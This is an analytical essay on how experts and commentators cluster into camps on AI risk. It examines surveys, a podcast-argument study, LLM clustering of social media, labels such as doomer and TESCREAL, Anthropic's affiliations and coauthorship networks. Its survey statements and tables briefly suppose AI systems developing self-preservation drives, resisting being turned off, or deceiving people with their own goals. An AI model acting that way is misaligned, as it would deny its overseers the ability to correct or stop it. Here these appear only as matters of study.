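| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | Controllable tool |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | Uncontrollable agent |
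| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | Neither |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Uncontrollable agent |

He then calculated the correlation, r, between the answers to each pair of statements, and drew a network of the strongest correlations. A line joins two statements if r is at least .25 and chance alone would rarely produce such a result (p below .05). Field saw two bundles of beliefs in this network, which he called the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI. These are also framings, because they determine whether a person thinks of AI risk as a question about software or about something closer to a new species. The bundles were also related to what people wanted. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, while those who wanted nobody ever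 to build it gave 1.8.

A correlation of .25 is fairly weak. Squaring it shows that the two answers share about 6% of their variation. If two yes-or-no opinions each divide a sample in half and correlate at .25, someone guessing the second from the first will be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The cut-off is only a minimum, but two statements can meet it and still predict each other poorly.

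Wording accounts for some of the bundling. "Catastrophic risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" are nearly opposites, so a link between them is unsurprising. But 43% agreed with the first and 77% with the second, so at least 20% agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions. They may think that the risks are exaggerated but still deserve attention.

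Opinions about whether AIs could be moral patients barely correlated with opinions on the other statements, although safety researchers agreed more strongly than other respondents that they could be. An expert's fear of uncontrollable AI is therefore weak evidence of whether that expert worries about the AI's own welfare.

The choice of statements also limited which bundles of beliefs could appear. The statements concern AGI, the nature of future AIs, and safety work, and none mentions bias, labour or corporate power. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Someone with this view could easily agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, and would then look like an accelerationist in the data.

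Field also asked how well people knew terms from AI safety research. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. People more familiar with instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) were less likely to think the risks are overstated (correlation of −.23).

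He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the causation could run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Converse's packages could also explain the link, since people who pick up the vocabulary of AI safety probably pick up its conclusions from the same sources. Most of the sample had not received this package, since 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. On this subject, many of the experts were closer to Converse's voters than to his candidates, so some weak correlations are unsurprising.

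The survey also included an experiment that could have tested dynamic constraint. If reading a text had changed one belief, Field could have checked whether others changed with it. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading a short text. Field randomly assigned each person either a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that avoided AGI and existential risk. The ratings hardly changed, which Field takes as support for the idea that robust worldviews exist. But it may only mean that a few minutes of reading rarely change anyone's mind. The experiment also had fewer than 30 people per text on average, so it could have detected only a large effect.

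### Two kinds of people or one scale

Field concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", but his network connects statements rather than people, so two very different populations could produce the same network.

Suppose 100 experts differ in how worried they are about AI, with most somewhere in the middle. The more worried experts are more likely to doubt that AIs could be switched off and to expect AIs to develop drives of their own. Their views on these statements will correlate, even though the experts don't form separate groups. Now suppose that 50 experts see AI as a tool and 50 see it as an agent, with nobody in between. Their views will correlate again, and the network of correlations may look the same in both cases.

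The spread of answers in Field's survey rules out the most extreme version of the second population, in which half the experts answer 1 and half answer 5. That split would give a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2, but the standard deviations for his nine statements lie between 1.03 and 1.32. These figures don't rule out two milder groups, since an even split between 2 and 4 would give a standard deviation of 1.

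Factor analysis identifies a few underlying dimensions that would explain the correlations among the statements. It could show whether the tool view and the agent view are opposite ends of one dimension or two separate dimensions, in which case a person could score high on both. Cluster analysis and latent class analysis group people with similar patterns of answers. They could estimate how many experts belong to each group and how many fit neither well.

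Sorting people into types and placing them on a scale can each mislead when researchers use only one of these approaches. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes simulated answers from 200 respondents in four separate, unordered classes. A model with a single underlying dimension fitted these answers perfectly, so types can look like a scale. In *The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems*, psychologists found in four samples that continuous dimensions described people better than types did, and they warned that looking for types in continuous data can produce spurious ones.

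*Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* therefore recommends that researchers compare both kinds of model and add taxometrics, a family of methods for testing whether the underlying structure consists of types at all. Hybrid models allow people to belong to types and still differ by degree within them, but even these models may not reveal how many types there are. *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development*, which uses a hybrid model, cites the argument that this question may have no good answer unless the groups are clearly separate.

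*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) reports a latent class analysis of 5,255 people, though not of AI experts. It sorted 43% of them into a class called Concerned Pragmatists, 29% into Extreme Alarm, 17.5% into Moderate Skeptics and 11% into AI Ambivalent. A latent class analysis is more informative than a correlation network because it gives the size of each class, with a margin of error, and the probability of each answer within the class. Members of the AI Ambivalent class, for example, had a 44% probability of being more excited than concerned about AI, the highest of the four classes.

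Three of these classes still look like steps on a single scale. People in Extreme Alarm were highly concerned about every risk in the survey, Concerned Pragmatists were worried but less so, and AI Ambivalent people were the most trusting. The Moderate Skeptics are the best candidates for a separate type because many were unsure. About a third did not know whether they trusted AI, and about a third did not know whether there was enough regulation.

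A single scale is a safer assumption for Field's experts than two separate groups, because it explains the correlations and nobody has yet found the gap that two groups would require. If experts did fall into two types, knowing an expert's type would reveal most of the bundle. A label such as "doomer" is less informative on a continuous scale, because it divides the scale at some point, and two people just either side of that point may agree with each other more than with the extremists on their own side.

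### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied arguments that people made in their own words, whereas survey respondents can only react to the statements a researcher gives them. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features two- to three-hour interviews with scientists, executives and writers. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the reasons for them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the results and made the final decision, which produced 1,943 relevant conclusions.

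The researchers sorted the reasons, or premises, into five types:

- Factual premises concern the present or the past. The AI scientist Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs.
- Forecasts concern the future. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually.
- Causal premises state that one thing leads to another. LeCun thinks people's own AI assistants would shield them from manipulative AIs, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email.
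- Definitional premises settle what a word covers. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes an AI companion app, said that true connection requires being deeply seen and understood.
- Evaluative premises state what is good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he valued and preferred human company over an AI's.

The models also labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on its topic. For three topics, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and asked whether the two conflicted. A pair conflicted only if no speaker could hold both conclusions. The models then looked for the root disagreements in each conflicting pair, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

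| | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic conclusions | 87 | 66 | 36 |
| Pessimistic conclusions | 106 | 36 | 29 |
| Pairs from different speakers | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots: causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Roots: forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Roots: factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Roots: evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
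| Roots: definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

The words "optimist" and "pessimist" are most informative about existential risk, where the two sides usually gave opposite answers to the same question. On jobs and relationships, most pairs of optimist and pessimist beliefs were compatible. For example, one guest may believe that companion apps comfort lonely people and another that the apps can manipulate children, and both can be right.

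On existential risk and jobs, the two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. In conflicting arguments about existential risk, facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the root disagreements. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. The models found seven disagreements between the two, four of which depended on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Koçak and colleagues cite a months-long collaboration between opposing experts that also traced disagreement about AI risk to forecasts and causal models rather than moral conflict.

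In Haas's terms, optimists and pessimists about existential risk appear to differ more in their causal beliefs than in their values. This finding is tentative because people often leave their values unstated. The language models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises and may have missed others. Values and definitions mattered most on the topic of relationships. Huberman did not dispute Kuyda's figures on loneliness, but he doubted that an artificial companion could replace a human one. However, there were so few conclusions on this topic that the excess of disagreements about values could be due to chance.

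The study also lends some support to Field's two framings. Koçak and colleagues summarised the debate about existential risk as a choice between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control it, while pessimists see a process that can develop in ways nobody foresees. This is close to Field's contrast between tool and agent, although the study used different material and a different method. The match isn't fully independent evidence, because the researchers named the contrast themselves after reading the models' catalogue of arguments.

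Some guests drew both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic, within one interview or across several. The researchers removed pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person before they calculated the conflict rates. There were 40 such pairs on existential risk, 18 on jobs and 14 on relationships. The proportion of these pairs (40 out of 9,222 on existential risk) doesn't show how many guests had mixed views, because nearly all possible pairs join different people.

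Attitudes also differed between topics in 174 of the 1,047 conclusions that touched on more than one. A conclusion might, for example, be optimistic about one topic and neutral or pessimistic about another. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine argued that the danger today comes from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from AI being too capable. The models classified this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability. Someone who knew only one of these ratings would probably have guessed the other one wrong.

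Each comparison behind the conflict rates stays within one topic, so the rates do not measure constraint in Converse's sense, such as whether a person who fears extinction also expects mass unemployment. OpenAI's Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction risk, yet in the podcast he was optimistic about jobs. A researcher would have to follow individual guests across topics to find out how common this combination is.

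Fridman's guests don't represent the whole AI debate either. The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk but only 50 about bias and discrimination, so the AI ethics community's main subject makes up little of the data. Guests from industry were somewhat less likely than academics to draw pessimistic conclusions, which may reflect their jobs or whom Fridman invites. The 9,182 pairs come from 193 conclusions, each of which appears in dozens of pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 9,182 independent pairs would be. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this overlap when they calculated the uncertainty of their results on root disagreements.

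The extraction seems reliable. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the models' chains of reasoning, found nothing invented, and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries that language models had written, not with the full interviews. The models' judgements of whether two conclusions conflict are less certain. All three models agreed on 86% of the pairs about existential risk, but on only 73% of those about relationships.

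### Clusters made by language models

Language models can also sort the speakers themselves. In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matt Brooks and Niki Dupuis describe an attempt to do this with people who discuss AI on Twitter. Brooks chose about 50 accounts by hand, then used data on who follows whom to find other influential ones. He removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. A language model summarised the views of the roughly 740 top accounts from some 400,000 tweets, and he used these summaries to sort the accounts into five groups:

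- The Pragmatic Safety Establishment expects AGI within five to ten years and thinks good institutions and engineering can make it safe.
- The High P(doom)ers think superintelligence will kill everyone by default and want an international moratorium.
- The Frontier Capability Maximizers want to reach AGI by building ever larger models, and treat safety as an engineering problem to solve along the way.
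- The Open Source Democratizers fear the concentration of AI in a few closed companies.
- The Paradigm Skeptics doubt that current methods lead to AGI and want more attention to present harms.

Brooks's groups partly match the ones people have drawn up by hand. His method split AI safety in two, roughly where Tegmark and Justen saw a division. It also produced a group around open-source software, which Bristow and colleagues mention but Justen does not list as a tribe. The populist right is missing, perhaps because few of its members are close to the original 50 accounts in the network. Starting from 50 labour activists or Republican governors would probably produce different groups.

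The description of the Paradigm Skeptics combines a technical doubt about AGI with the moral view that the harm AI does today should take priority. Many people probably hold both views, but a researcher could expect AGI soon and still consider labour exploitation more urgent. A short summary of a group makes such views seem to belong together, and readers cannot tell from it how many members hold only one of them.

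Brooks and Dupuis also had a model extract about 34,000 claims from posts on Bluesky, whose users lean left, and Truth Social, whose users lean right. They grouped claims with similar meanings and found 30 topics that users of both platforms actively discussed. The model then listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement. Brooks and Dupuis warn that it sometimes cited a post that meant the opposite, because it had missed a joke or sarcasm. A reader also noticed that the text and the chart gave different figures for how negative the posts were. The finding that positive views of AI were rare on Bluesky is probably more reliable, because Brooks and Dupuis searched the posts by hand and struggled to find any that clearly presented AI as a force for good.

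This kind of clustering is useful for exploring more text than anyone could read, and it can find positions that earlier maps left out. It does not establish that the groups exist as communities or how many there are, because a clustering method can return five clusters even when opinions vary continuously. The results also depend on what people choose to post. Someone with a large audience may repeat the opinions that followers expect and keep quiet about the rest, which would make opinions look more closely linked than they are.

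Researchers could check such clusters by repeating the analysis with different starting accounts and different models to see whether the same people stay together. They could also measure static constraint directly by sorting accounts by their posts on one question, such as when AGI will arrive, and trying to predict their posts on another, such as open-source models.

### The Orthodox and Reform list

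Bundles may be loose even within one community. In November 2022, Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, divided people who worry about AI risk into an Orthodox branch, centred on Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a Reform branch. Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI, and he counted himself as Reform. He listed eight differences:

| Subject | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
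| What decides our fate | A few elite engineers | World events in general, since they all affect AI |
| Public outreach | Of limited value | Close to a moral duty |
| Main danger | A deceptive AI with its own goals | Bad people with powerful AI, at least as much |
| Safety research on today's systems | Of little interest | One of the few ways to test ideas |
| Speed of the crisis | Hours or days | Decades of visible warning |
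| A drastic act to stop dangerous AI | Much discussed | Might cause the disaster it aims to prevent |
| Norms of mainstream science | Too slow, so reject them | Win mainstream science over |
| Power of pure intelligence | Enough to take over the world | Limited without energy, machines and human allies |

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with six of the statements on one side and two on the other. A commenter under Aaronson's own post counted five Reform answers, two Orthodox and one that was neither. Another commenter objected that the list splits the real clusters instead of separating them from each other, because many people who don't expect doom are still wary of public campaigns. Daniel Kokotajlo defended the Orthodox side on the first four points and thought Aaronson had described it basically correctly there, if lopsidedly, but he called the last four points unfair.

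These answers come from only a few readers who volunteered them, and a score of six to two is consistent with the eight opinions being either linked or unrelated. If people chose a side on each point by tossing a coin, 29% of them would still split six to two or more unevenly. A single mixed score therefore shows that someone can hold opinions from both sides, but finding out whether the opinions tend to go together would require many people to answer all eight questions.

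The reader with the six-two split later conceded that opinions on AI risk correlate, often for good reasons. For instance, people who expect AGI to come from larger versions of today's models have more reason to do safety research on those models. But the reader worried that two well-known examples would draw people towards whichever was nearer their own views, narrowing the range of opinion in each group. If this happened, Aaronson's list would become more accurate because people had read it, much as Converse's packages produce agreement that people would not have reached on their own.

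## Labels people choose and labels others give them

Many more people put a label in a social media profile, or get one from an opponent, than answer eight questions about AI in public, as Aaronson's readers did. A label is quick to check, but its value as evidence depends on who applied it. Three people may hold the same views even though one claims a label, another refuses it but keeps the friends and funders associated with it, and a third is given it only by critics.

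### Labels people claim

Someone who adds "e/acc" to a Twitter profile is telling strangers that they side with the accelerationists. This is better evidence of identity than a shared opinion, because the person chose the word. It is usually fair evidence of belief too, since few people advertise a movement they disagree with. But in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres reports that Marc Andreessen's profile for a while contained the word "TESCREAList", a term Torres had coined to criticise people like him. Andreessen may have meant it as a sincere description, a joke or a taunt.

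The label "effective altruist" does not reliably identify who belongs to AI safety. Some effective altruists work only on global poverty or animal welfare and take no interest in AGI. Many people who joined AI safety in 2023, including Hinton and Bengio, came from outside the circles around LessWrong and Open Philanthropy.

The reputation of the "effective altruist" label has also changed. Sam Bankman-Fried took a job at a trading firm after talking to William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, who argued that people could do more good by earning a lot and giving it away. Bankman-Fried later founded the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and he turned out to have defrauded its customers. Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. Someone who stopped using the label afterwards may hold the same beliefs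 as before about malaria, future people and AI but not want to be associated with Bankman-Fried, or may have decided that the fraud exposed a flaw in the philosophy. An outsider who sees only that the label has gone from a profile cannot tell which is true.

Surveys that ask people in AI safety whether they call themselves effective altruists have a similar problem. Suppose 60 of 100 people in the field used the label in 2022, and another 100 joined in 2023, 10 of whom used it. The share would fall from 60% to 35% even though nobody had dropped the label or changed their mind. To find out what happened, researchers would have to survey the same people more than once and ask about their beliefs as well as the label.

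The decline of the "e/acc" label since its peak in 2024 is just as ambiguous. If Justen is right that the Tech Right absorbed the movement's outlook, its ideas gained power in Washington even as fewer people put the label in their profiles.

### Labels people decline

Sam Altman has questioned the "branding" of longtermism, but he has also said that building safe AGI matters because "galaxies are indeed at risk". Torres takes the second remark as a sign that Altman thinks like a longtermist. Torres may be right, but one remark is weak evidence that someone holds a moral philosophy.

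A better approach is to ask about the belief without using the label. Interviewed by Sirius (2023) in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres agreed that many people in Silicon Valley would not call themselves transhumanists. Torres suggested asking them whether they support re-engineering the human organism, and expected many to say yes. A survey could test this guess.

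Torres also said in the interview that longtermists avoid mentioning their actual goals in public because doing so would hurt their image. People do hide unpopular beliefs, but anyone who suspects this needs other evidence, such as what the person has written elsewhere or funded. Otherwise accepting a label and refusing it would both count as evidence of membership, and nobody could show that they didn't belong.

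Readers learn more from a person's refusal of a label when the person explains it. For example, the person who reposted Tegmark's essay dropped the label "effective altruist" over the race to superintelligence, so readers also learn their view of the race.

### Labels opponents apply

People mostly use "doomer" to describe others rather than themselves. AFP's guide, on eNCA, uses it as a heading and reports that accelerationists go further and speak of a well-financed doomsday "cult". Prospect applied "doomer" to members of the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in 2023.

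These writers disagree about who the doomers are. AFP includes Max Tegmark and Dario Amodei, whose company builds the kind of system Yudkowsky wants to ban. Torres reserves "doomer" for people like Yudkowsky and places Tegmark's Future of Life Institute among the moderates, because it asked for only a six-month pause. A reader can guess that someone called a doomer takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but not what that person wants to do about it.

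Opponents can still describe a group accurately. Someone can expect disaster from AI without calling themselves a doomer, and people who share a worldview may not have a name for it. Torres and Timnit Gebru argue that this is true of the people behind the race to AGI.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres published their argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, introduces the paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, where it asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. According to Jaiswal's 2025 summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, histories of eugenics and transhumanism, and reporting on the projects and money that connect those figures' organisations. They concluded that seven movements form a single bundle, which they called TESCREAL, an acronym of the movements'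 names.

| Movement | Main idea | Link to the others, according to Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthumans" with much longer lives and greater abilities | The backbone of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Technology allows endless progress and self-transformation | The first organised form of transhumanism, from the late 1980s |
| Singularitarianism | Technological change will outrun human understanding, perhaps through self-improving AI | A variation of transhumanism |
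| Cosmism | People will merge with machines, upload their minds and reshape the universe | Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian, wrote a manifesto for it |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky, another former Extropian, founded LessWrong in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do the most good | Rationalist methods applied to ethics |
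| Longtermism | People in the far future matter as much as people today | Grew out of effective altruism and drew on Bostrom, also a former Extropian |

The argument has six steps:

- The movements share an ancestry. Early transhumanists included leading eugenicists such as Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and the later movements developed from transhumanism or from each other.
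- They share members. Altman and Elon Musk, for example, each have links to several of them.
- They share a vision of the future in which AGI brings either utopia or extinction.
- They share discriminatory attitudes inherited from eugenics, including a preoccupation with IQ. Torres cites a report that leaders of effective altruism tested a system for ranking members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.
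- Their supporters are rich and influential. Gebru and Torres name eight current and former billionaires who together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.
- These ideologies therefore drive the race to build AGI, although not everyone in the race believes in them.

In *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry, Torres explains why believers would want to race. If AGI is the only likely route to utopia, people should build it as quickly as they can while making sure they can control it.

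Several of these movements do share origins, but that is weak evidence of what people believe now. Contributors to the Extropian mailing list included both a future co-founder of DeepMind and Yudkowsky, who later came to want AI development stopped. Justen writes that in 1998 Yudkowsky had called reaching the Singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". Effective altruism fits this shared history less neatly than the other movements, because it began in Oxford and rationalists influenced it only afterward.

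The evidence for shared members and attitudes comes mainly from leading figures. That suits a study of who started the race, since a few founders and investors can start a company. But an email by Bostrom or a speech by Musk is weak evidence about a typical LessWrong reader.

The movements helped launch the race. Justen describes how Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel at a party after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Thiel gave them their first major investment within weeks. Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was another early investor. However, Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google also expect to make a lot of money from AI. A researcher could find out how much the ideologies matter today by comparing companies whose founders came from these circles with those whose founders did not.

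The billions of dollars are hard to interpret as a single total because Gebru and Torres's list includes both Andreessen, a donor to the Tech Right's campaigns, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money for AI safety.

### Objections and replies

Brennan objects that the label merges people who disagree about nearly everything that matters in AI policy. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't kill everyone. Andreessen thinks delaying AI will lead to the deaths of people it could have saved. But Brennan grants that both men assume human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly share assumptions about voting and free speech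 that would stand out to a medieval peasant.

Torres had already described a range of positions within the movement, from doomers to accelerationists, with moderates in between. Torres and Brennan therefore agree that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions but want opposite things. Those assumptions may help explain why anyone set out to build AGI, as Gebru and Torres asked. They don't help predict someone's view of a moratorium, because "TESCREAList" covers both people who want to ban advanced AI and people who want no regulation at all. Yudkowsky, whom Torres calls a leading doomer, is closer to Torres than to Andreessen on this question, because Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, as Brennan points out.

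Brennan's other main objection is that Torres treats everyone who believes one of the ideas as believing all of them. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Brennan adds that many people in these movements accept some of the movements' stranger conclusions and reject others, which they call "getting off the crazy train". Some work on preventing engineered pandemics but give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Others take AI risk seriously but reject the idea that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. It would be a mistake to infer such a person's beliefs from the logical conclusions of longtermism.

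Torres replied in an FAQ that not everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals, for example, don't count. This answers the objection if a TESCREAList is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, which is how the Truthdig article first defines the word. But the article later defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". By that definition, a regular LessWrong reader who gives to malaria charities through effective altruism would count, whatever they thought about AGI or posthumans. So would anyone in Extropianism, singularitarianism or cosmism, since Torres treats all three as variations of transhumanism.

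The first definition is based on beliefs and the second on affiliation. A writer who uses affiliation to decide who belongs to a group, and then uses the first definition to describe what its members believe, assumes that affiliation predicts belief.

Sirius, who once edited a transhumanist magazine, told Torres that many of the transhumanists there were liberals or leftists. Torres agreed that the movement varies and mentioned the democratic socialist James Hughes. Torres said the term is meant to capture the techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects of that", which Torres thinks have become the most influential. That is a reasonable aim for a critic, but a term that picks out the worst aspects of seven movements is a poor guide to their average member.

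By October 2023, Torres knew of nobody besides Andreessen who had embraced the label. The commentator Richard Hanania accepted that the bundle exists but preferred to call it the "tech right", and Torres said that the two terms mean the same thing. They differ if "Tech Right" is used in Justen's sense, because his Tech Right opposes the AI safety community that Yudkowsky helped to found.

Critics of AI safety still use the argument. In November 2026, *Whose Safety?* drew on it to connect the AI safety movement to eugenics. The paper also says that AI companies design their published safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with communities. A reader could accept that criticism without accepting any claim about Extropians.

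### Does Anthropic belong to the AI safety community?

Anthropic warns about the dangers of advanced AI and also builds it, so whether it belongs to the AI safety community depends on how we define membership.

Anthropic's stated beliefs suggest that it belongs to the community. Its founders reportedly left OpenAI over safety, and one of its guiding principles, which Justen quotes, is to "make decisions that maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". *What Is AI Safety?* contrasts its own broad definition with a narrower one, the Catastrophic Conception, in which AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophic harm from future systems. Anthropic fits both definitions, but so do OpenAI and DeepMind, whose leaders signed the same statement on extinction as Amodei. If the community consists of everyone who professes to fear a catastrophe, it includes the leaders of OpenAI, the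 company Anthropic's founders left.

A stricter test would require members to oppose the race to superintelligence, as one of Tegmark's two camps does. Anthropic would probably fail this test, since Torres's encyclopedia entry lists it with OpenAI and DeepMind among the companies racing to build AGI.

Anthropic and its staff are harder to classify by the labels they use. Justen writes that the company tries to play down its connections to effective altruism and LessWrong, so a list of organisations that call themselves effective altruist would leave it out. But a company can decline that label and still present itself as devoted to AI safety. Gebru and Torres argue that the safety label is too easy to claim and lets companies pose as guardians of humanity's future while they make unsafe products and avoid accountability. According to Justen, many of Anthropic's safety staff come from circles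 influenced by effective altruism, but that background does not show what they call themselves now. Some have written openly about their doubts over working at a company like Anthropic, so its public wording cannot be taken to represent their views.

Personal and financial ties are the strongest evidence that Anthropic belongs at least to the wing of AI safety around Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was a leading figure there until 2024, married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive, Dario. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until he resigned in 2024. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were major early investors in Anthropic, in 2021. Justen values their stake at more than $500 million and reports that they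 moved it in early 2025 to a nonprofit vehicle outside Open Philanthropy.

Some of these ties are better evidence than others. A marriage shows that two people know each other well, but not that their organisations agree. Muehlhauser's board seat is stronger evidence, because it gave a senior AI safety grantmaker a say in running the company. An investor may want to influence a company, make money from it or both. Ties can outlast the agreement that produced them. DeepMind got its first major investment through Yudkowsky, but that is weak evidence that Google DeepMind is part of his circle today.

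Outsiders classify Anthropic according to what they already think of AI safety. AFP considers Amodei the best representative of the doomers inside the industry. Accelerationists also place the company on the safety side, but they suspect it talks about danger to win rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. AFP reports that Andreessen and his allies spend heavily on elections and that Anthropic now leads an effort to match their spending. Its opponents therefore have practical reasons to place it in the other camp, whatever its leaders believe.

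People in AI safety are divided over Anthropic. AFP mentions that critics call Amodei's stance hypocritical, but doesn't identify them. In Justen's account, they are mostly people around Yudkowsky. Anthropic's defenders around Open Philanthropy have closer ties to the company. Those ties may have made them more sympathetic, but they may equally have formed the ties because they already agreed with its strategy.

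Calling Anthropic hypocritical is different from saying it never belonged to the community. Critics rarely call Andreessen a hypocrite for funding AI companies, because he has never said that AI might kill everyone. They call Anthropic hypocritical because its leaders say they share the community's fears. Some critics may doubt that the leaders believe what they say, while others may accept that they do but think they have talked themselves into building what they fear.

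## Shared collaborators and shared funding

Outsiders can often see from records who writes papers with whom and who funds whom, so a researcher can sort people into groups without asking what they believe. Inferring beliefs from those records is harder, since outsiders cannot see, for example, whether Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings.

### Sorting researchers by their papers

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller wanted to know whether researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover AI or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics, safety or security.

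Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand, using surveys of the two fields. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "power-seeking" and "jailbreaking", while the ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "facial recognition" and "labor rights". In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore had a language model check the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword. It kept 6,442, written by 20,690 authors. Two human annotators checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

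The keywords also determine each paper's label. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches, divided by the number it matches from both lists. For example, three safety keywords and one ethics keyword give a score of 0.75. A paper with a score of 1 counts as pure safety, one with 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Authors are scored the same way, from all their papers combined.

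| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

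### What 83.1% homophily means

Homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves, is measured in a network as the share of links between members of the same group. Here it was 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

Their own definitions rule this reading out. A pure safety or pure ethics author has never written a paper that matches a keyword from the other field. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore cannot have written a paper together, because its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. Homophily among pure authors alone would be 100% by definition, so the links between the groups must involve mixed authors.

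The other results suggest that the calculation put every author, including the mixed ones, in one of two groups. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% go to another safety author, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. These figures and the 83.1% fit together exactly if there are only two groups, with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 crossing over. The same arithmetic reproduces the results for smaller networks, from which Roytburg and Miller had removed the best-connected authors. So the 83.1% probably means that people who lean towards safety mostly write with others who lean towards safety, and likewise for ethics. This is still a strong tendency, since random pairing would put only about half of the links within a group.

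Some of the similarity between co-authors is automatic, however, because their labels come from papers they share. Two people who wrote all their papers together will always get the same label, whatever they think of the other field. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions that had shuffled labels or rewired links, and found that chance could not explain the result. But shuffling and rewiring remove this automatic similarity along with any real preference, so the comparison cannot separate the two. A better test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

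### Steps between researchers

Researchers who have never worked together may share a collaborator. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Chloe, Ana is two steps from Chloe. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs of authors are within a few steps of each other.

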